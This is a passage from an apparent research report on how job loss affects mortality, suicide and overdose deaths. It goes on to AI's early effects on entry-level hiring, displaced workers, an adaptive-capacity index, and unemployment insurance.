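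## Job loss, suicide and drug deaths

Few people of working age die in any given year, so researchers need thousands of records to find out whether losing a job shortens lives. Sullivan and von Wachter matched Pennsylvania pay records to a federal list of US deaths up to 2006. They followed about 21,600 men who had each worked for a single firm with at least 50 employees from 1974 to 1979. About 7,300 of them left between 1980 and 1986, at a time when their firm's workforce was at least 30% below its peak.

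From 1987 to 1993, about 515 of every 100,000 displaced men died each year, compared with 367 of every 100,000 others. To allow for differences in age and earlier earnings, the two economists estimated

ln[pᵢₜ / (1 − pᵢₜ)] = βDᵢₜ + δxᵢ + effects of age and calendar year

Here pᵢₜ is the chance that man i dies in year t if he was alive at the start of that year. Dᵢₜ equals 1 once he has lost his job in a mass layoff and 0 otherwise, and xᵢ describes his earnings in the 1970s. A layoff multiplies the odds of dying by e to the power of β. Two to three years after a layoff, β was 0.69, so the odds roughly doubled. The effect stayed high for about five years and then shrank, but after 16 years or more β was still 0.13, which means the odds were about 14% higher.

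The early risk to any one man is small. If 4 in 1,000 men would normally die in a year, doubling the rate means that 8 die. But if even a slightly higher risk lasts for the rest of his life, a man who loses his job at 40 can expect to live 1.0 to 1.5 years less. The economists value a whole life at $5 million and estimate that losing a year and a half costs a man roughly $100,000, on top of about $200,000 in lost earnings.

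Men who lost their jobs in their thirties and forties lost more of their expected lifespan than men who did so in their fifties. Those over 60 had almost no long-run increase in their risk of death, perhaps because they could soon draw a pension and use Medicare. This explanation fits the evidence that unemployed people feel better once they reach pension age.

Lost pay could explain much of the long-run effect. Among these men, earnings 10% higher in the 1970s went with a death rate about 5% lower. Displacement cut long-run earnings by 15% to 20%, which would imply an increase in the death rate of

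0.15 × 0.5 = 7.5% to 0.20 × 0.5 = 10%

Sullivan and von Wachter calculate that this is between half and three quarters of the long-run increase they found. That calculation would be misleading if depression or illness had both lowered a worker's pay and shortened his life. They therefore compared groups of workers, defined by characteristics such as age, industry and the size of the old employer, because someone whose pay falls sharply after leaving an unusually well-paid industry may be no more ill or depressed than anyone else. Groups that lost more pay did have larger increases in deaths, but in most samples the link was 40% to 50% weaker than among individuals. Personal differences therefore probably explain some, but not all, of the link among individuals.

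Results from Europe are mixed. In studies that Sullivan and von Wachter cite, Swedish men who lost their jobs in closures had higher death rates for up to four years, and Norwegians who lost theirs when plants downsized were somewhat more likely to die afterward. Finnish researchers found no increase. Job loss harmed men's mental health in Austria, but a Danish study of stress-related illness found no effect. Nordic workers usually lose less pay than Americans and keep their health care, which may protect them. The European studies also followed people for a shorter time. Sweden and Finland both have generous welfare states, so welfare alone can't explain why their results differ.

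### Deaths of despair

The Pennsylvania study counted deaths from every cause. The economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton focused on suicide, drug poisoning and alcoholic liver disease, which they call "deaths of despair". In 2015 they reported that death rates among middle-aged white Americans had been rising after decades of decline, and that these causes were a large part of the reason. The increase was mostly among people without a four-year college degree.

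Case and Deaton don't think falling income alone can explain this. In a 2017 paper they described disadvantages that build up over a lifetime. Each generation of white Americans without degrees started work with poorer prospects than the one before, and bad jobs then made it harder to stay married and healthy. A man could be at risk without ever having lost a job if the factory that hired his father had stopped hiring by the time he left school.

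On this account, a brief fall in income should do much less harm. Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues point out in *Lives versus Livelihoods* (2025) that Case and Deaton saw no sign that deaths of despair rose during the Great Recession of 2007 to 2009.

It is hard to test whether a decades-long decline causes deaths, because so much else changed over the same period. Researchers have therefore looked for events that damaged an area's prospects at a known date.

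### After the car plant closes

*Association Between Automotive Assembly Plant Closures and Opioid Overdose Mortality* (Venkataramani, Bair and colleagues, 2019) examined 30 local labour markets, ten of which had car assembly plants close between 2002 and 2009. It compared 29 heavily industrial counties in those ten areas with 83 in areas where the plants stayed open. In 2001, about one in every 100,000 working-age adults in each group of counties died of an opioid overdose.

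Five years after a closure, the yearly death rate in affected counties was an estimated 8.6 per 100,000 higher than if they had followed the trend in counties without a closure, where the rate was about 12 per 100,000 at that point. The range of uncertainty is wide, from 2.6 to 14.6. The increase was largest among white men.

| Group | Extra opioid deaths per 100,000 in the fifth year |
|---|---|
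| All adults aged 18–65 | 8.6 |
| White men aged 18–34 | 20.1 |
| White men aged 35–65 | 12.8 |
| White women aged 18–34 | 6.4 |

The increase among older white women was smaller and could be due to chance. Estimates for other ethnic groups were also generally smaller, but these counties had too few people from those groups to rule out a serious effect.

The death certificates didn't list occupations, so nobody knows how many of the dead had worked at the plants. Many of the men under 35 were probably too young to have worked there long. Their deaths fit Case and Deaton's view that poor prospects, and not just lost wages, can do harm. In less industrial counties, the effect of a closure was much smaller and could be due to chance. People didn't leave the closure areas in unusual numbers, but something else could have raised deaths there at the same time. The sample also contained only 2.7%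 of the country's working-age adults.

Studies of trade have found similar effects. Justin Pierce and Peter Schott examined a 2000 change in US policy that exposed some counties to much more Chinese competition than others. According to a summary by Finkelstein and colleagues, fatal overdoses rose among working-age people in the more exposed counties. Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that job losses from Chinese competition raised young men's death rates relative to young women's.

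Robots are a closer parallel to AI than imports are. According to Penn LDI, a health-economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, *Death by Robots?* (2022), by O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani, found that the spread of industrial robots between 1993 and 2007 raised death rates among both men and women aged 45 to 54. Deaths from overdose, suicide, homicide and heart disease all increased. Heart disease isn't one of Case and Deaton's causes, but it fits the idea that money worries and stress damage people's health. *Economic Opportunity, Drug Overdose Mortality, and Disability*, a research brief by the same three researchers, adds that the harm seemed smaller where safety nets were more generous and communities were closer.

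There is less evidence about suicide alone. *Ecological factors associated with suicide mortality among non-Hispanic whites* compares 704 commuting zones and reports that suicide was less common where more people worked in manufacturing. For each standard deviation increase in manufacturing's share of jobs, the suicide rate was 7% lower among men and 12% lower among women aged 20 to 64. Since most factory workers are men, the result for women suggests that the link extends to people who don't work in factories. But comparing places provides weaker evidence than studying a factory closure with a known date, because industrial areas may differ from others in many ways.

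### Drugs, diplomas and other explanations

The economist Christopher Ruhm argues that the drugs themselves were the main cause of the rise in overdose deaths. He compared counties between 1999 and 2015 and found that these deaths rose more where the economy did worse, but the link was weak and mostly reflected other differences between the counties.

The timing supports him. *Causes of Excess Deaths in the US Compared With Other High-Income Countries* reports that doctors began overprescribing opioids in the late 1990s and that fentanyl, a far stronger opioid, has spread since 2013. The groups most at risk have also changed. KFF, a health-policy research organisation, reports that opioid death rates in 2023 were highest among Native Americans, at 49.8 per 100,000, and Black Americans, at 37.9. Over a decade, the rate had risen by more than 700% among Black Americans and by 140% among white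 Americans. Fentanyl reaching new groups of drug users could explain that change, but the long decline of white working-class life can't.

Both explanations may be partly right. People's prospects may affect how many of them take opioids, and how many die depends on what is in the drugs. The car-plant study accounts for nationwide changes in supply, but it can't rule out that heroin dealers happened to reach the closure areas first.

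Novosad, Rafkin and Asher raise a different problem with any comparison of education groups over time. As more people finish school or college, the group that doesn't finish becomes smaller and more disadvantaged. Its death rate can rise even if nobody's health gets worse.

In a hypothetical group of 100 people, each person's risk of dying never changes. Ten have a death rate of 1,000 per 100,000, thirty have a rate of 400, and sixty have a rate of 200. At first, the forty at highest risk lack a diploma. A generation later, only the twenty at highest risk lack one.

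death rate without a diploma, at first: (10 × 1,000 + 30 × 400) / 40 = 550

death rate without a diploma, later: (10 × 1,000 + 10 × 400) / 20 = 700

The rate has risen by 27%, although no one's risk has increased. The rate among people with a diploma has also risen, from 200 to 250, because twenty people with a rate of 400 have joined that group.

To avoid this, Novosad and colleagues compared people in different years who held the same rank in the education distribution, such as the bottom tenth. They still found rising death rates among middle-aged white Americans, but mainly among the least educated. The problem Case and Deaton described was real, but it seems to have affected a narrower group than everyone without a degree. This dispute doesn't affect the car-plant results, because they compare whole counties.

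### Why a recession can save lives

If losing a job is dangerous, a recession should raise the death rate. Finkelstein and colleagues asked more than 300 experts how the Great Recession had affected the death rate. Half predicted that it had risen, and 27% predicted that it had fallen.

Relative to other places, death rates fell where unemployment rose most. For each percentage point that unemployment rose in a commuting zone between 2007 and 2009, its age-adjusted death rate was 0.5% lower. The average rise of 4.6 points implies a death rate about 2.3% lower. The effect seems to have lasted at least ten years, though the later estimates are less precise. All of the benefit went to people with no more than a high-school diploma.

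About three quarters of the people whose deaths the recession prevented were 65 or over, and most of them had no job to lose. Finkelstein and colleagues think cleaner air was an important reason, because pollution fell along with economic activity. They estimate that cleaner air could account for between a fifth and all of the effect. Deaths in traffic accidents also fell.

Both this finding and the Pennsylvania one can be true of the same town. Suppose a town has 100,000 adults, of whom 1,000 die in a normal year. In a recession, 1,000 long-serving workers lose their jobs for good, and deaths among them double from four to eight. Cleaner air and safer roads prevent 27 deaths among everyone else. The town has 23 fewer deaths than usual, a fall of 2.3%, even though four workers died because they lost their jobs.

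Sullivan and von Wachter give similar reasons for thinking their results don't conflict with lower death rates in recessions. Long-serving workers who lose their jobs are a small share of the people a recession affects. Most people lose little of their lifetime income and may gain some free time, but the displaced men mostly ended up working as much as before for less pay.

Suicides and drug deaths also fell, which is harder to explain. From 2010 to 2016, deaths of despair were 1.4% lower for each percentage point that local unemployment had risen, the opposite of what happened after the car plants closed. One possible reason is that recessions end, so a builder who lost his job in 2009 could expect home building to recover, whereas a closed assembly plant rarely reopens.

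There is little evidence for that explanation. When Finkelstein and colleagues separated areas that recovered quickly from those that recovered slowly, overall death rates seemed to fall in both, though neither result was precise enough to rule out chance. Like the import studies, their study would miss any harm that occurred everywhere at once. Ten years may also be too short to see the full effect. Finkelstein and colleagues cite research by Schwandt and von Wachter showing that people who enter the labour market during a recession have higher death rates decades later, which is close to what Case and Deaton would expect.

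Places with high unemployment tend to have more overdoses. *A Critical Review of the Social and Behavioral Contributions* cites a study of 2006 data in which a 1% increase in a county's unemployment rate was associated with a 4.6% higher overdose death rate. But a county with high unemployment in 2006 may have been in decline for thirty years, so such figures are weak evidence of what happens when a healthy local economy has two bad years.

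### The fall in overdose deaths since 2023

American overdose deaths peaked at 112,418 in the year to August 2023. By the year to April 2026 they had fallen by 40%, to an estimated 66,937, according to *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths* (Dasgupta, 2026). That is 19.5 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with about 32 at the peak and 1.1 in 1979. Deaths still rose in 430 counties in the year to March 2026, while the national total fell by 12%, according to *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling* (Jennings, 2026).

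Suicide is less common than fatal overdose, but the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention still counted about 49,000 suicides in 2023, or roughly 14 per 100,000 people. Accidental overdoses were the third leading cause of death among Americans aged 16 to 65 from 2018 to 2023, and suicide was the fifth, according to *Suicide and Drug Overdose Mortality Among Washington State Workers*.

Nearly all of the fall in overdose deaths involved fentanyl. In *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses*, Midgette and Reuter (2026) note that fentanyl deaths halved in about two years, while other overdose deaths have stayed at 21,000 to 22,000 a year since 2018. They doubt that treatment explains much of the fall. More doctors began prescribing buprenorphine, a medicine for opioid addiction, but the number of patients taking it hardly changed. From 2023, pharmacies could sell naloxone,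 which reverses an overdose, without a prescription, but an early study found that only about 9% stocked it. Midgette and Reuter think changes in the drug supply are a likelier explanation, perhaps including a shortage of the chemicals that traffickers use to make fentanyl, but they call the fall largely a puzzle.

Overdose deaths fell by 40% in under three years, and it is hard to name anything in the working lives of less educated Americans that improved as much in that time. The fall is therefore good evidence against using overdose deaths as a measure of despair. Despair could have stayed the same, or grown, while the drugs became less deadly.

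But the fall doesn't show that plant closures were harmless. If closures increase overdose deaths in proportion to the usual rate, a closure that adds 8.6 deaths per 100,000 where the usual rate is 12 would add only 0.7 where the usual rate is 1. Laid-off workers in two different decades could be equally desperate but die at very different rates, depending on which drugs were for sale. A safer drug supply would prevent many of these deaths without restoring the lost jobs.

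### What might carry over to office workers

The Pennsylvania results seem more likely than the overdose results to apply to office workers, because they don't depend on a particular drug. If a claims clerk permanently loses 15% to 20% of her pay, along with her health insurance, her risk of dying early could rise for some of the same reasons as a steelworker's. The size of that increase is uncertain, because nearly two thirds of the displaced Pennsylvania men had worked in steel or other durable goods, they lost their jobs around a severe recession, and the records contained too few women in long-held jobs to study. A clerk who finds similar work at similar pay within a few months would probably face much less danger.

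Office workers also start with a lower risk of overdose than many manual workers. *QuickStats* (2022) puts the 2020 overdose death rate at 42.1 per 100,000 workers overall, but 162.6 for those whose usual occupation was in construction and mining and 117.9 for those in food service. None of the six occupational groups with the highest rates did office work. The same proportional increase in risk would therefore cause fewer deaths per 100,000 clerks than per 100,000 builders. An office worker's risk could come closer to a car worker's if she had little prospect of similar work and lived in a town with few other employers and a dangerous drug supply.

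Cleaner air seems to have saved lives in the Great Recession, but job losses from AI might not bring the same benefit. Pollution fell then because people were producing and buying less. An insurer that replaces its clerks with software still handles as many claims, so the clerks could bear the risks of losing their jobs without any improvement in their neighbours' health.

Young people may be at risk too. After the car plants closed, opioid deaths rose most among men under 35, and people who start work in a recession have higher death rates later in life. If insurers stop hiring junior clerks, some of the people harmed will not count as displaced workers because they never had the job.

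## Whom AI is affecting so far and how well they can adjust

Payroll records can show whether fewer young people are finding work. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analyzed records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. They divided occupations into fifths by AI exposure and compared how employment in each had changed since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

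They found no sign of job losses across the economy. Employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. If each group had started with 100 young workers, the exposed group would now have 89 and the other group 110:

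shortfall = 1 − 89/110 = 0.19

Employment of young people in exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed work. Total employment in this age group fell by only about 2%, because less exposed occupations took on more young people, so the 19% gap doesn't mean that a fifth of them lost their jobs. The gap for young workers has grown steadily from 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

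The fall in young workers' employment in occupations exposed to AI comes mostly from reduced hiring. Since 2022, young workers have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and this is at least as true in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Employers have cut jobs mainly by not replacing people who leave.

The type of AI use seems to matter too. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, publishes estimates of how often people in each occupation hand Claude a whole task and how often they use it to help with their own work. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users mostly hand over tasks, and this link was weaker for older workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace knowledge from textbooks and written procedures more easily than knowledge people pick up on the job. New graduates bring mostly the first kind. For example,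 a junior claims clerk knows the rules for a valid claim, while a senior one can also tell when a claimant is lying. The evidence for this explanation is thin, because the link with textbook knowledge is no longer significant once the researchers account for how many people in each occupation have degrees.

### How much of the gap is due to AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the whole gap. Education is the biggest complication. In a sample of firms going back to 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the gap to 9 points. In the sample that starts in 2021, the same comparison shrinks the gap from 19 points to 6, which could be due to chance.

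If something other than AI has hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller estimates are closer to the truth. But AI may be harming graduates because it is good at what they learned in college, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect it is meant to isolate. The data can't show which explanation is right.

Employment in the exposed occupations was also changing in unusual ways before ChatGPT. Young people's employment in them rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations up to mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the pandemic boom. If nothing else had been driving the decline, it should have stopped in late 2022, when relative employment was back to its earlier level, but it continued for more than three years after that.

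A Census Bureau survey shows a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth fell relative to the least exposed fifth by 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in the survey, a drop that could be due to chance. The gap is nearly the same in both sources for professional, information and financial services, at 21 points in the survey and 23 in the payroll records. The discrepancy comes mostly from education, health and public administration. So the evidence is fairly strong for employers like insurers, but 19% is a poor estimate for the whole country. ADP's records also include few very small firms, where some of the missing young workers may have found jobs.

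Other researchers find little or no effect from AI. A review from Brookings, a research institute in Washington, calls the evidence inconclusive. It describes a study by Eckhardt and Goldschlag in which unemployment rose less in occupations exposed to AI than in others. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that job advertisements in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. They attribute the decline to rising interest rates.

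Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that their estimate hardly changes when they adjust for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and that the gap kept widening after rates peaked. This is only partly convincing, because their measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods. Lambert and Schindler found that remote work explains much of the apparent effect of AI on young people, perhaps because firms are reluctant to train beginners remotely, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce that result in the payroll data.

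The Brookings review considered the first version of the payroll study, from 2025. The gap has since widened for another year, which makes a temporary hiring slump a less likely explanation. AI is probably reducing entry-level hiring in exposed office work, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

AI's effect on the whole labour market still seems small. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026) estimates that AI reduced American job growth by about 16,000 a month over the previous year and raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points.

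### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Employers' announcements suggest a larger effect. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that employers cited AI for 120,136 planned job cuts in the first nine months of 2026, about 21% of all planned cuts and more than for any other reason. But American employers lay off about 1.6 million people a month, so these cuts amount to less than 1% of layoffs over that period.

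The monthly figures also dropped sharply in the second half of the year. AI had been the leading reason for job cuts every month from March to July, but employers cited it for only 3,462 cuts in August, according to the *August Challenger Report* (2026) from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks job-cut announcements. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports an October figure of about 1,200.

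These numbers depend on the reasons employers give for layoffs. The Brookings review points out that a chief executive can blame AI more proudly than admit to overhiring after the pandemic. The numbers could also miss layoffs caused by AI, since an insurer that quietly cuts twenty clerks may give no reason.

Some of the money going into AI creates jobs building data centres, but a 55-year-old claims clerk is unlikely to get one. In *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs compared 319,000 of these new jobs with the 208,000 job cuts that employers have blamed on AI since May 2023.

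### People who have lost jobs in exposed occupations

Early results for displaced workers are discouraging. Lichtenberg reports on an analysis by Goldman Sachs economist Pierfrancesco Mei, who used a government survey of more than 15,000 people who lost jobs between 2016 and 2025. Those displaced from AI-exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. They took about five weeks longer to return to full-time work if they were 35 or over, and about three weeks longer if they were under 35. The younger workers also held fewer temporary jobs before returning to full-time work.

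Mei classified people by occupation, so the survey doesn't show that AI took their jobs. A programmer laid off because her employer over-hired in 2021 counts the same as one replaced by software. People in exposed occupations also tend to have more savings, and some may have searched longer because they could afford to. The one-year figure is probably the least certain, because few people displaced since the start of 2025 had been out of work for a full year by the latest survey in January 2026.

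The delay matches what happened after earlier waves of technology. *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the 'scarring' effects* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a study in which Mei and Jessica Rindels followed more than 20,000 Americans, some born in the 1950s and 1960s and others in the 1980s. They identified the occupations in which technology had cut employment most in each decade since 1980. People displaced from these occupations took about a month longer to find work and often ended up in more routine jobs. Over ten years, their real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who were never displaced, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers.

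Younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much as other workers, much like the resilient workers in the Swedish closures. But people displaced by technology between the ages of 25 and 35 still accumulated less wealth, mostly because they bought homes later, and were less likely to be married at any given age.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics survey of January 2026, which Mei used, shows a similar age gap among all displaced workers. Among those who had held their jobs for at least three years, 72.9% of people aged 25 to 54 were working again, compared with 57.3% of those aged 55 to 64. Some of the older group had probably chosen to retire.

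About as many displaced workers had found new jobs as in the survey two years earlier, but among those who went from one full-time job to another, the share earning at least as much as before fell from 62% to 49%. The total number of displaced workers, including those with less than three years in the job, rose from 6.3 million to 7.4 million. These figures cover every cause of job loss, so they are better evidence about the job market AI is entering than about AI's own effects.

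### Why new graduates and older workers can both lose

Young people seem to be coping well in Goldman's figures, while the payroll study suggests they are the main losers. Both can be true because the studies cover different people. Goldman studied only people who had a job to lose, which excludes young people who can't get hired, such as a 23-year-old whom no insurer will take on.

Suppose the insurers in a city employ 1,000 claims clerks. In a normal year 100 clerks leave, and the insurers replace them with 60 new graduates and 40 experienced people. Then the insurers adopt software and fill only 50 of the vacancies, 20 with graduates and 30 with experienced people. They have hired 40 fewer graduates than in a normal year without laying anyone off.

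Suppose one insurer closes its claims department and dismisses 30 clerks. Because hiring has fallen, they have to compete for 50 vacancies instead of 100. A 30-year-old clerk may switch to sales or go back to college. A 57-year-old who has spent her career learning one kind of insurance has fewer options and less time to recover the cost of retraining. The fall in hiring therefore harms older clerks who lose their jobs as well as graduates looking for their first.

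In September 2026, American employers hired the equivalent of only 3.4% of their workforce and laid off 1%, Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*. The four-week average of new claims for unemployment benefits was the lowest on record. Few people are losing their jobs, but those who do are looking for work when hiring is low. Goldman expects these conditions to last another year before AI displaces larger numbers of workers. It notes that routine jobs have tended to disappear during recessions, rather than gradually, and not return.

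None of these studies shows whether graduates or older workers lose more in total. An older worker may lose a larger share of her salary, but a graduate who starts late has forty years of earnings at stake. Manning and Aguirre cite research that found people who left college during a recession were still earning less years later.

Earlier technologies often had the opposite effect on new entrants. In his 2025 *Discussion of "AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers"*, the economist Dimitris Papanikolaou describes research he did with Kogan and others on American workers from 1980 to 2010. When a technology increased demand for an occupation, newcomers' earnings rose, but existing workers' earnings fell slightly because some lacked the new skills. If AI later increases demand for claims specialists who can supervise software, the graduates who get those jobs could gain at the expense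 of today's experienced clerks.

### Measuring who could cope with losing a job

Manning and Aguirre's adaptive capacity index is an attempt to identify in advance the occupations whose workers would struggle most. It combines four measures for each occupation:

- The median worker's savings and investments minus unsecured debt, leaving out homes, businesses and vehicles.
- How similar the skills are to those that other occupations need, giving more weight to occupations with many jobs or good growth prospects.
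- How densely jobs are packed into the places where people in the occupation live.
- The share of workers aged 55 or over, which counts against the occupation.

Savings in dollars and ages in years can't simply be added up, so Manning and Aguirre convert each measure to a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which an occupation is above or below the average. They then take the mean:

score = (z_savings + z_skills + z_density − z_age) / 4

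A hypothetical occupation might have workers with low savings (−0.8), slightly less transferable skills than average (−0.2), average density (0) and an older workforce (+0.6). Its score would be (−0.8 − 0.2 + 0 − 0.6)/4 = −0.4. Finally, the researchers rank the occupations from 0 to 100, so that a rank of 30 means a higher capacity to adapt than 30% of American workers.

Exposure and adaptive capacity are correlated at 0.50, so on average the people most exposed to AI are also better able to change jobs. This is mainly because exposed occupations tend to pay well and to be in cities. Exposure correlates at 0.59 with savings and 0.43 with population density, but only 0.23 with transferable skills. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity.

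| Occupation | Tasks exposed to AI | Adaptive capacity rank | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (general) | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |
| Office clerks (general) | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Medical secretaries | 62% | 23 | 831,000 |
| Interpreters and translators | 82% | 29 | 53,000 |
| Insurance claims clerks | 54% | 30 | 229,000 |
| Receptionists | 58% | 30 | 965,000 |
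| Financial analysts | 50% | 99 | 341,000 |
| Web designers | 68% | 100 | 111,000 |

*Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 6.1 million people, or 4.2% of the workforce in its sample, are in both the quarter most exposed to AI and the quarter least able to adapt. Most do clerical and administrative work, and 86% are women. They are spread fairly evenly across the country, with somewhat higher shares in college towns and state capitals, where universities and government offices employ many clerks.

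The web summary of a book chapter by Manning and Aguirre gives a lower figure of 3.3 million, based on a sample of 300 occupations. Their working paper covers 356 occupations, which raises the number of workers in the sample from about 132 million to 145 million. Adding occupations can bring in more vulnerable workers and also shifts the cut-offs for the top and bottom quarters. The full text of the chapter, dated January 2026, also gives 6.1 million, so the web summary probably describes an earlier version.

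Even the later figure depends on the cutoff. Claims clerks and receptionists, at 30, are just outside the lowest quarter, and including them would add nearly 1.2 million people.

### What the index leaves out

The index ranks occupations, so Joan and Peter, who were both claims clerks, would have the same rank despite her savings and her much better local job market. An employer or government that used the index to decide who needed help would treat them alike.

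Papanikolaou also questions the choice of measures. Leaving out home equity, the main form of saving for many households, may make some older clerks look poorer than they are. He would prefer to weight the four measures by how much each one reduces the harm of losing a job. With equal weights, a high density of jobs can offset a lack of savings, even though people still need money for rent while they look for work.

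A more serious weakness is that the jobs a displaced clerk might move to could be shrinking too. Manning and Aguirre calculate skill transferability as

Tᵢ = Σⱼ Nⱼ(1 + gⱼ)sᵢⱼ / Σⱼ Nⱼ(1 + gⱼ)

Nⱼ is the number of jobs in occupation j, gⱼ is its projected growth over ten years, and sᵢⱼ is how similar its skills are to those of occupation i. Suppose a clerk could move to one of two occupations. One has 100,000 jobs, no growth and a similarity of 0.9. The other has 300,000 jobs, 10% growth and a similarity of 0.5.

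T = (100,000 × 0.9 + 330,000 × 0.5) / 430,000 = 0.59

If AI then eliminates half the jobs in the more similar occupation, T falls only to 0.55. If it halves both occupations, T doesn't change, because the formula averages similarity and doesn't count openings. A clerk could therefore have skills that suit many occupations and still find no openings in any of them. Manning and colleagues acknowledge that the index is less informative when AI hits related occupations together, and that the number of available jobs may then matter more than workers' own characteristics.

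The index also doesn't measure how people react to losing a job. Manning and colleagues say it covers the chances of finding work and the likely pay, but not insecurity or the loss of meaning and identity. Savings and nearby jobs are relevant to well-being, since money and the prospect of work have predicted more accurately than personality who suffers. But two secretaries with the same savings and prospects may feel very different a year after a layoff, and a ranking of occupations couldn't show which of them will be depressed.

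Nobody has yet tested the index against what happens to people who lose their jobs to AI. The latest government survey allows only a crude check. In January 2026, 69.2% of people displaced from sales and office jobs were working again, compared with 65.3% of those from management and professional jobs, whereas the index implies that the professionals would do better. The difference could be due to chance, the groups are broad, and the comparison ignores pay and savings, so it is a reason for caution about the index more than a refutation of it.

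### Harm to people who keep their jobs

Most people in exposed occupations still have their jobs, but some may be losing pay. In the ADP records, the real base pay of people who stayed with the same employer grew more slowly in exposed occupations, at all ages. The difference was small, although the records leave out bonuses and overtime. Edlich and Slok (2026) report a larger effect in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study from the investment firm Apollo. They compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and estimate that real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7% lower where workers used AI heavily, and 10.7% lower in the worst-paid quarter. They found no effect on employment. The two studies measure exposure differently and track different people, so it isn't clear which is more accurate.

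AI can also change the work itself. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan compares a job to a sandwich in which the bun, checking and supervision, grows while the meat shrinks. Some employees will welcome that, but a translator who used to choose every word and now corrects a machine's draft may feel that she has lost her profession, even though she keeps her salary. There is little direct evidence on how common this is. The Brookings review cites a study by Jiang and others in which people in occupations more exposed to AI worked longer hours and were less satisfied with their employers, which fits the idea that AI can make a job worse without eliminating it.

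Fear of being laid off next could affect many more people than layoffs do. In an October 2024 Pew Research Center survey of American workers, 52% were worried about the future use of AI at work, and 32% expected it to leave them with fewer job opportunities.

Newswise's *Results Challenge Previous Findings on Unemployment and Mental Health* reports that in the German study that put 69% of unemployed people in a resilient class, the state of the economy affected people's well-being before they lost their jobs but not while they were unemployed. This suggests that fear of a layoff does some harm of its own, and that the fear grows when people see layoffs nearby. George Bonanno, one of the researchers, concluded that people are more stressed when they fear a layoff than when it happens. That goes too far, because the German men whom Clark and colleagues studied were much less satisfied after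 becoming unemployed than in the year before. But fear can still do more harm in total because it affects more people. Suppose worry lowers the well-being of 100 clerks by a quarter of a point each, and ten of them then lose their jobs, which lowers theirs by another three quarters of a point. Worry would account for 25 of the 32.5 points lost.

The best study so far of AI and well-being over time is more reassuring. *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers* (Giuntella, König and Stella, 2025) compared Germans in occupations more and less exposed to AI between 2000 and 2020 and found no significant average effect on life satisfaction or mental health. When the study used workers' own reports of their exposure instead, it found slightly lower satisfaction with life and work among those more exposed. The data end two years before ChatGPT, when office workers had little reason to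 expect that software would soon do some of their writing.

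## What income support, wage insurance and retraining achieve

A claims clerk who loses her job to software may need money while she looks for work, extra income if her next job pays less, or training for a different occupation. The United States has tried all three, and researchers have measured how each affected the people who received it.

### Money during the search

American unemployment insurance typically replaces up to half of a worker's earlier pay, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How Did COVID-19 Unemployment Insurance Benefits Impact Consumer Spending and Employment?* It lasts 26 weeks in most states, and only people with a recent record of paid work qualify.

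*Consumer Spending During Unemployment* (Ganong and Noel, 2019) used bank records to follow 182,000 households that received unemployment benefits. Their everyday spending fell by 6% when unemployment began, then by less than 1% a month while the benefits lasted. In the month the benefits ran out, it fell by 12%. Families also cut back on essentials, with grocery spending down 16% and drugstore spending down 15%, according to Microeconomic Insights' *Consumer spending during unemployment*.

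These households could have known months ahead when their benefits would end, yet many hadn't saved for it. Ganong and Noel estimate that about a third of those still unemployed at that point put so much weight on the present that they spend roughly what comes in each month. Ganong and Noel also calculate that extending benefits does four times as much to keep spending steady as raising the weekly amount. Longer benefits would have helped Peter through his year of searching but made no difference to Joan.

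More generous unemployment benefits appear to lengthen unemployment only slightly, although the usual objection to benefits is that they encourage people to stay unemployed. *Disemployment Effects of Unemployment Insurance* (Cohen and Ganong, 2024) combines 57 studies of this effect. It finds that journals were about eight times as likely to publish a statistically significant result as an insignificant one, which made the effect look larger than it is. After correcting for this, the paper estimates that raising American benefits by 10% lengthens unemployment by 3.4%, or about five days for someone who would have been out of work for 20 weeks. Paying benefits for 10% longer adds about three days for the same person.

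Cohen and Ganong also calculate that the best replacement rate for the United States is 28% of earlier pay, less than states typically provide. Their formula weighs steadier spending against the cost of longer unemployment but leaves out any effect on health.

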